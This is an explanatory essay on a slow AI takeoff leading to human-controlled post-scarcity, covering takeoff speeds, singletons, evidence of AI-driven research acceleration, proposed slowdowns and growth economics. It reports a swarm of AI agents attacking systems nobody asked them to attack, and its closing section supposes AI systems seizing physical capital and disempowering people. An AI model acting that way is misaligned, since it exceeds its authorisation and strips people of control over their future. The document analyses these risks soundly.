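# Post-scarcity under human control after a slow AI takeoff, and the world after a singleton

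## What is the scenario, and what do its terms mean?

Post-scarcity under human control is a scenario for the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI). In it, AI systems improve gradually over years or decades, people stay in charge of them, and humanity then lives for a long time in material plenty, with bodies and minds much like today's. Technologies that would change human nature, such as those for greatly extending life, deeply altering the mind and copying minds into computers, come last. They may come only after the rise of a "singleton", a single authority above every other in the world. The scenario draws on a debate about how fast AI will advance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on world order and utopia, and more recent attempts to describe a good future with AI.

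The dates here are invented to show the order of events. From about 2030 to 2055, AI systems go from rough parity with skilled people to far beyond them, and governments, courts and firms have time to notice and fix problems. From about 2055 to 2150, machines do nearly all the necessary work. People live in abundance, still vote and legislate, and can still reverse what AI systems do. Medicine is excellent, but someone born in 2060 expects to grow old and die. After 2150 the remaining capabilities arrive, in a world that may by then have a singleton or may still be divided among independent powers. The exact years don't matter, but the length of the middle stage does, because eighteen months would hardly count as a way of life.

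The story depends on four conditions:

- The transition is slow enough for institutions to learn from early failures before AI systems become too powerful to correct.
- The economy becomes productive enough to cover ordinary needs and most wants at very little cost, which takes automated physical work as well as automated thinking.
- Somebody shares the output widely enough that it reaches people who no longer earn wages.
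- Humans keep control long enough, meaning for the whole of the middle stage.

A society has to get through the transition only once to meet the first condition, but to meet the last it has to keep control every year. If the chance of losing control for good were 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 95 years from 2055 to 2150 would be about 38% (0.99 multiplied by itself 95 times). The 1% is made up, but the calculation gives some idea of how hard it is to keep control "for a long time". The third stage also assumes that the most far-reaching capabilities lag well behind the abundance, because they are hard or because people hold them back.

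### Two ways to measure a takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far above it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measured it in calendar time. According to the research group AI Impacts, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

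"Slow takeoff" has a looser meaning here than in Bostrom's work. A takeoff counts as slow if it lasts years to decades and institutions can respond along the way, so the term includes the longer takeoffs that Bostrom called moderate.

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines a slow takeoff by economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades, so a "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest economic change in history. Christiano expects that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world, so growth has to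 pass through the intermediate rates on its way up.

The two measures can give different results. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually while the AI-driven part of the economy is still small. That part grows faster than the rest and eventually dominates, but it has little effect on total output until AI is close to transformative, so the takeoff is slow in technology but fast in GDP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, has a more basic objection to the growth measure. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone dies, with no period of explosive growth, in which case Christiano's test would never give a result. Calendar time is probably the better measure for this scenario because institutions need time, though growth still matters for explaining where the abundance comes from.

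A smooth takeoff can also be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still terrifying. The post discusses Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The model is old and serves here only as an illustration. It has no sudden jumps, but the whole transition fits within one American presidential term, and a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would have time for only one attempt. Gradual progress alone therefore doesn't satisfy the first condition. Whether the actual pace of AI leaves enough time is an empirical question.

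### Abundance and control

Post-scarcity is a condition in which society can meet everyone's ordinary material needs, and most of their wants, at very little cost. Some goods stay scarce however rich the world becomes, because their value lies in having more than others have. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both of them.

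Human control means that humans, through institutions they can correct, still make the decisions that determine where society goes, and can reverse what AI systems do. A parliament that signs whatever its AI advisers draft is no longer making the decisions, and a government that decides freely but cannot undo the results has also lost control. Humans can keep control in this sense while machines do almost all the work, including most of the research and administration. People could also be rich, healthy and safe under AI systems they had no power to overrule, which would be post-scarcity without human control.

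Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI systems, without any single takeover. Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very likely to last an extremely long time. Irreversible disempowerment would be a case of lock-in, and so would a permanent human dictatorship.

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physics and economics allow. These would include the transhumanist capabilities, which change human nature: radical life extension, cognitive enhancement, the redesign of mood and mind, and whole brain emulation. Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it thinks and behaves as the original would. In the middle stage of the scenario, civilisation is rich but still well short of technological maturity.

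### The singleton, and what could come after it

In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) named the opposite case a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

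The concept is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no central office. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour one another. As the code spreads, outsiders lose more by not joining, and if compliance is easy enough to monitor and enforce, joining becomes the self-interested choice for everyone left. Once the code is universal, and prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it counts as a singleton. However, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach.

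All these forms can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, but they needn't have much else in common. A singleton may contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, so that its subjects would hardly notice it in daily life. The term "singleton" doesn't specify whether humans are in control. They are in control in a world republic whose voters can change its course, but not under a machine that nobody can correct, even if it treats them well. Whether a singleton would be good is a separate question.

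"Post-singleton" is not an established term, and it has two natural readings. It can mean the world after a singleton has formed, as "post-revolutionary" describes a country after its revolution. On this reading, which fits the scenario's third stage, the singleton still exists. The term can also mean the world after a singleton has ended. A singleton is by definition able to fend off threats to itself, so it would end only if that ability failed or if it chose to dissolve itself. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might be perpetually stable.

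### Bostrom's ladder of utopias

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) provides terms for describing how radical a good future might be in the final stage. The book is about a "solved world", in which superintelligence has arrived safely and people use it well. Bostrom distinguishes five kinds of utopia, each more radical than the one before. Daniel S. Smith's blog review, *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, lists them in order. The right-hand column below matches them to the scenario.

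| Kind of utopia | What life is like | Place in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Better governance and culture | Wiser laws and customs; scarcity, illness and toil remain | Necessary from the first stage onwards |
| Post-scarcity | Resources are abundant, but people still work to put them to use | Start of the middle stage |
| Post-work | Nobody has to work, though some may do so for status | Most of the middle stage |
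| Post-instrumental | Effort has no practical point even in private life | Boundary between the middle and last stages |
| Plastic | People can reshape their bodies, minds and moods at will | Last stage |

The largest step is from the third rung to the fourth. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains it in a review of *Deep Utopia*, using Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, which people might cope with by building a culture of leisure around hobbies, sport, art and conversation. Deep redundancy sets in when machines would do almost anything better than people, including the things people do to improve themselves. Hammerton mentions two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, making exercise unnecessary, and brain editing that installs new skills without study.

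Both examples are transhumanist capabilities, which arrive late in the scenario. People in its middle stage would therefore face full shallow redundancy but only partial deep redundancy. An AI could plan their gardens and holidays better than they could, but they would still have to run to stay fit and practise to learn the piano. The fourth rung of the ladder thus falls partly in the second stage and partly in the third.

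Bostrom doesn't expect the middle stages to last long. In the Clearer Thinking interview he says that the solved and plastic worlds might come "perhaps not long after" the transition to machine intelligence, if things go well. The scenario departs from him by assuming the middle stages last longer. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, another review, goes further than Bostrom and argues that a future in which *Homo sapiens* rules a solved universe with its biology and desires intact is a fantasy, because any humans who lived to see such a world would want to change. This seems a strong objection to the idea of unmodified humans at technological maturity. It is weaker against a middle stage, but only until the means of change exist.

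### Rival visions

This scenario is one of several competing pictures of a good outcome. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorts the hopes of people in his field into four visions, which he admits are caricatures. In the first, helper AIs do specifically what humans want them to do. In the second, autonomous AIs act in the world as they think best. The third relies on making biological human brains far more capable, by enhancing them or merging them with AI. The fourth is not to build transformative AI.

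The scenario's middle stage matches the first vision, whose supporters, according to Byrnes, also typically expect a slow takeoff. Its last stage adds the third vision, so the scenario puts in sequence two visions that Byrnes lists as alternatives. Byrnes discusses mind uploading mainly as one route to autonomous AI that people could trust, starting from an emulation of an unusually decent person, whereas in the scenario it is a late option for people who want it for themselves. Byrnes sees no sharp line between helper and autonomous AI, and his worry that competition would erode human supervision bears directly on the fourth condition.

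*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a broader survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, groups visions of the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) into five overlapping clusters. In one, abundance and better negotiation tools make cooperation more beneficial than conflict. In another, the priority is a liberal order in which no one can impose a utopia on others and everyone has a right to leave. "Waypoint" visions aim for a safe intermediate state in which humanity keeps its options open and continues to think. In "cosmic bargains", humanity gets a guaranteed share of the universe by agreement with its AI successors. In "preference extrapolation", AI works out what people would want on reflection and then brings it about.

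The author treats these as ingredients that can be combined, and the scenario combines some of them. Its middle stage has the abundance of the first cluster and could serve as a waypoint, since people would put off the most irreversible choices until later. It also resembles what the survey calls bounded transhumanism, which favours healthier and longer lives but stops short of uploading and runaway self-modification. The scenario, however, postpones those steps without ruling them out.

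The survey's most useful finding is that most positive visions describe a stable end state but skip the dangerous transition before it, when AI is advancing, the means of coordination are unfinished and power is still contested. A scenario that begins with a slow takeoff does somewhat better, because the transition is its first stage. But calling the takeoff slow doesn't explain who uses the extra time, or what stops a last scramble for position before abundance arrives. The scenario must also account for a second transition, from the middle stage to the last. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* claims that a world where AI cures cancer and leaves everything else alone is probably unstable, since someone will push further. The paper offers little argument for this, but it is a reason to doubt that the middle stage would last, and the scenario needs an answer to it.

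The survey also helps explain why the scenario leaves the singleton optional. In its account, people who expect defence to be easier than attack tend to find multipolar worlds stable and attractive, while those who expect the reverse may reluctantly prefer a singleton because they think only a singleton could last.

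## Is a slow takeoff still plausible?

The scenario needs at least several years, and preferably decades, between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. The main threat to that timetable is AI that does AI research. Each model could speed up work on the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. But research also tends to get harder over time, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The speed of the takeoff depends largely on which of these effects is stronger.

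### The condition for runaway progress

An AI company that buys no more chips and leaves all its research to AI systems can still improve its software, meaning the algorithms that determine how much capability it gets from each chip. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, and slows down if it yields less than one.

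In the usual model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up research, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate increases only if λ/β, the number of software doublings that one doubling of research input produces, is greater than 1.

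Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ/β is 2, the next three doublings take about eight and a half months, six months and four months, and efficiency in theory becomes infinite less than three and a half years from the start. If λ/β is one half, the next three doublings take two, four and eight years.

People still do much of the research, which makes the condition harder to meet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply three numbers: the return to research (λ/β above), the rise in research effort when models become more capable, and the rise in capability when software becomes more efficient. Progress can accelerate without more hardware or people if the product is greater than 1.

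The paper roughly estimates that the return to research is now about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling about once a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. On these rough numbers, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, so productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point.

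Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over the whole period could understate today's value. The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 0.5 instead of 1, each point would have to add about 30%. Two of the paper's economists work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a METR research note (2026), they call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

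### What could slow it down

Even a million AI researchers with good ideas might have to wait for chips to test them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. Nobody knows how far better thinking can replace experiments, and the one attempt to estimate this was inconclusive. Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so if a company stopped adding chips, its software gains might run out too.

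More chips require money, electricity and data-centre sites. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That pace cannot last unless spending keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. It might for a while, since more capable AI earns more revenue to spend on chips. But local resistance is already blocking some construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

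AI may also speed up only part of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a harvesting robot that may pick only the low-hanging fruit. Code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. If training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing power needed for one only doubles the overall efficiency. AI could therefore produce a burst of rapid progress that ends when the easy improvements are gone.

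Of the things that could slow AI down, the gap between narrow and broad abilities would help this scenario most. Computers can check code and mathematics automatically, so AI is relatively easy to train on both. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in such tasks than in broad abilities. AI might then be far superhuman at writing software years before it could run a hospital. This would give most institutions extra time, but those that deal with cyberattacks would get less, because hacking is largely software work.

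### The evidence at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long the people took. A model's horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. In the original series, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

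*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

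Ordinary work seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or *AI 2027*, the well-known fast-progress scenario, would imply. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that scored highest on the ECI, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

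The companies' own figures point towards acceleration. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding tool. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which the company's model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

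Most of these numbers measure activity. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, and a company can spend heavily on agents before they discover anything. METR tried a more direct test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR put the human work behind each 1% gain at about 16 hours. Six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions, but they started from a highly optimised version, after most of the easy improvements had been made.

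The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a METR team that investigated Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarizes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase. In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained twofold acceleration. The safety report for its Claude Opus 5.5 model estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's estimate is higher partly because it includes internal models that Anthropic hasn't released.

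Outsiders can't check much of this. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

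A doubling of the pace doesn't contradict the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Their condition concerns progress without more hardware or people, while Anthropic's overall pace also depends on how much of both it adds. AI could also double the speed of research without increasing it further. And the ECI is based on benchmarks, so it could rise twice as fast while progress on messy work stayed slow. Still, a doubling within about a year, after decades in which AI did little to improve itself, makes a takeoff lasting decades less likely than it looked in 2025.

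### Forecasts of the pace

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort can grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows two and a half times. Total research effort would therefore rise sharply once AI contributes as much as people do. The paper also projects that growth in effective training compute (hardware and software gains combined) will slow from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold, which would still allow another ten-million-fold increase over ten years.

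The paper shows that even a takeoff slow enough to last a decade might not help much. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People and institutions wouldn't have sped up to match, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some fields would accelerate more than others, with mathematics advancing quickly and slow experiments holding back drug development, but governments would still face far more decisions than usual.

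The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth can last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Fast growth can also stop. A 1960 model projected from past trends that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

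These examples are good evidence against assuming that acceleration will continue, but they don't settle the speed of the takeoff. Chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate for more than 40 years despite the fall in research productivity, because companies kept adding labour and money. Forethought argues that AI will supply research labour far faster than companies could hire it. Thorstad argues mainly against explosive growth sustained over several orders of magnitude. He says that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion, but that rate is close to what the scenario needs.

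Forecasters disagree as much as theorists. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects a fast transition, and Mowshowitz says that METR's findings at Anthropic put events several months ahead of that scenario. He adds that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could fully automate its own improvement in less than a year. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

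Forecasters in a METR pilot study in August 2025 were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) gave 8%. They answered before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so their figures may be out of date. Even if human-level AI arrives late, a slow takeoff isn't guaranteed, since AI could take until 2050 to match people and then far surpass them within two years.

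### Choosing to go slower

Developers and governments could also slow AI down deliberately. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive used the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind about a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

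The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported Amodei, and OpenAI had already paused training on its newest model for about two weeks. The American and Chinese governments, which matter most, were hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China said the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which may help in an emergency but doesn't limit the pace of development.

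*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for a law requiring companies that train a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and moved the start of its next big training run from November to January. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

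These delays are small. The AI Futures Project has modelled them, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates with wide uncertainty. A 60–90 day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if applied throughout the takeoff, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, for which the 14-day waits would total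 12 weeks.

Outsiders can't easily verify even these steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original training date and that Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept selling new models in the meantime, releasing two ten days before its shares began trading. However, the delay itself is probably real, because the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

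Competition limits how much one company or country can slow down alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. If America wants to stay ahead, it has perhaps a year for caution, and somewhat more if chip export controls slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

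A slowdown lasting decades would be harder still, because the rules would have to keep tightening. Governments can count chips and inspect data centres, but better software reduces the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten. The decline would probably be slower, since a slowdown would also leave researchers fewer chips for experiments. But an agreement would still have to cover ever smaller projects and survive many changes of government, while the reward for breaking it grew. Without such an agreement, a takeoff lasting decades depends on the technical brakes, since the choices companies and governments are now making would add a year or two at most.

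## How would gradual AI progress make goods abundant?

The middle stage of the scenario depends on post-scarcity. At present, the supply of human work limits how much an economy can make. Machines have raised that limit many times, but people still had to run them, repair them and decide what they should do. AI and robots could take over those jobs too, and factories can make more chips and robots whenever somebody pays for them.

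### From cheap thinking to cheap goods

The process starts with desk work. An AI model costs a lot to develop but very little to copy, which is why *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as "synthetic labor" as well as a kind of capital. A firm that wants another human accountant has to find one and pay a salary. If an AI model can do the job, the firm needs only more chips and electricity, so competition should push the price of accounting down towards the cost of running the chips.

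Robots could later do the same for physical work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work, in which case manual workers might do better than office workers for a while.

Once machines can do both kinds of work, factories can in effect make labour. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, notes that a society can't accumulate more than one brain per person, but it can keep adding computers and robots. Robots can build chip plants, power stations and more robots, so each year's output adds to the next year's workforce. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that such self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even without help from AI research.

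Automation has long raised output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that at least 87% of productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. Machines get better at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people do, so the economy gains each time a task passes from people to machines. The 87% estimate is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic". It falls to 57% under a different assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another.

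Software, advice and design should become cheap first, since they consist almost entirely of thinking. A tax return or a building plan needs no materials, and an AI system can deliver it anywhere. The price of housing would fall less. Suppose design, paperwork and management make up 20% of the cost of a new house (an invented figure). If AI did all of that for nothing, the house would still cost 80% as much, because the builder has to pay for land, materials and work on site. Robots could cut the cost of materials and site work, but they can't make more land in the middle of a city.

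Care will probably also take a long time to become abundant. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some tasks for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. In farming, machines already do much of the work and about two thirds of income goes to capital, so AI has less labour left to replace. Energy could become more expensive before it becomes cheap. Robots may eventually make and install solar panels at very low cost, but data centres and robot factories will need a lot of electricity in the meantime. For some years, people might get excellent legal help for free and still be unable to afford rent.

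### What 30 years of growth would do

If output grows at a rate g per year, after 30 years it is (1 + g)^30 times as large. The last column of the table applies this to an imaginary country with a constant population and an initial output of $50,000 per person.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 30 years | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.8 times | about $91,000 |
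| 10% | 7.3 years | 17 times | about $870,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2,600 times | about $131 million |

Jones reports in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. Another 30 years at that rate would make the imaginary country about as rich as today's richest countries, which still have plenty of scarcity. After 30 years of 10% growth, a tenth of the country's output, shared equally, would give everybody 1.7 times today's average. That would probably be enough for the scenario. China grew at close to 10% a year for three decades by catching up with richer countries, but no country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for that long.

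In the simplest model of an economy where machines do all the work, output is proportional to capital. Growth equals the share of output invested times the yearly output of each dollar of capital, minus depreciation. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear and gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital. If labour stopped mattering and those numbers stayed the same, growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. To reach 10%, each dollar of capital would have to produce 75 cents a year, and to reach 30% it would have to produce $1.75. Machines that replace workers remove the ceiling on output, but growth is fast only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce. At 10% a year, output takes 24 years to grow tenfold, so even with very capable AI, abundance could take a generation.

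Energy sets a further limit. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. If energy use rose in step with output, 30 years of 10% annual growth would bring it to about 350 terawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Thirty years at 30% would bring it to about 52,000 terawatts, nearly a third of that sunlight. Growth of 30% could not continue much longer on one planet unless the economy got more out of each unit of energy or produced things that need little of it.

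### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

Most economists who expect modest growth from AI have bottlenecks in mind. The usual way to describe these is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Suppose that making anything takes two kinds of task, in amounts x1 and x2. Output is then

Y = (a1·x1^((σ−1)/σ) + a2·x2^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where the weights a1 and a2 add up to 1. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, both tasks are essential.

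With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1/(0.5/x1 + 0.5/x2).

Let x1 be thinking and x2 physical work, both starting at 1, so that output is also 1. If AI multiplies thinking by ten, output rises to 1.82, and if by a hundred, to 1.98. Output can never more than double, because the first term can only shrink toward zero while the second stays at 0.5.

As thinking becomes ten times as plentiful, its share of all costs also drops from 50% to 9%, and physical work makes up the rest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities whose productivity doesn't grow take up a growing share of spending. AI could therefore do an enormous amount of useful work while making up a small part of measured output.

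The ceiling rises only if x2 does. If everyone who used to do the thinking took up physical work, x2 might double, and the ceiling would go from 2 to 4. Robots could keep raising it. But if an essential physical task proved impossible to automate, the economy would still need human workers no matter how much computing power it had, as *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues.

Jones and Tonetti give a more general formula. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of current costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity σ of 0.5, infinitely good software would add about 2% to output. Output would rise by 50% if machines became infinitely good at the thinking work that people could do remotely at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of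 the economy. That gain would be less than 20% at their preferred σ of 0.3, while at 0.75 output would more than triple. Estimates of σ come from today's industries, and nobody knows what it would be in an economy full of capable AI.

Under the formula, output rises much more when s is large. If machines took over 95% of the economy, output could rise 20-fold with σ = 0.5, but less than fourfold with σ = 0.3. So post-scarcity doesn't strictly require full automation, but machines would have to take over most of the work.

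Human control could itself be a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human checking of its work, would prevent explosive growth. The scenario requires people to keep doing that checking. If oversight now made up 1% of all costs, Jones and Tonetti's formula would allow output to rise 100-fold with σ = 0.5 and about sevenfold with σ = 0.3. So keeping people in charge probably wouldn't rule out abundance, though growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at oversight.

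### When people stop being the bottleneck

Growiec and colleagues describe what might happen as AI removes these limits. In their framework, output depends on physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and on the thinking that directs it, which people or AI can do. Capital and thinking are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

As long as AI is only a tool, or can fully automate only some of the essential tasks, human thinking remains the main limit on growth. Fully automating some tasks boosts growth more than using AI as a tool does, and the boost may last a long time. But workers and spending then shift to the tasks that machines can't do, and growth again depends on people.

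Transformative AI, as Growiec and colleagues call it, could do every economically valuable task better than people. Its software could quickly spread to all available hardware, so thinking would no longer be scarce. Chips, robots and other physical capital would become the new bottleneck, and output would grow only as fast as they did. Growth would probably speed up, because people can build capital much faster than they can raise and educate more people.

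That growth might not benefit people. In a "dual" economy, AI systems control their own earnings and buy their own chips and robots, while people run a separate economy. Suppose the two start out equal, and the human economy grows at 2% a year while the AI one grows at 30%. After 30 years the human economy would be less than 0.1% of the total, even though it had nearly doubled. People could still be better off than before, as long as AI systems respected their property and didn't outbid them for land and energy. Growiec and colleagues also consider a last case, in which AI takes all the physical capital and decides what people get, if anything. In either case, world output could grow at a record pace without post-scarcity for humans. The scenario therefore requires transformative AI, or something close to it, with people still in charge of the machines.

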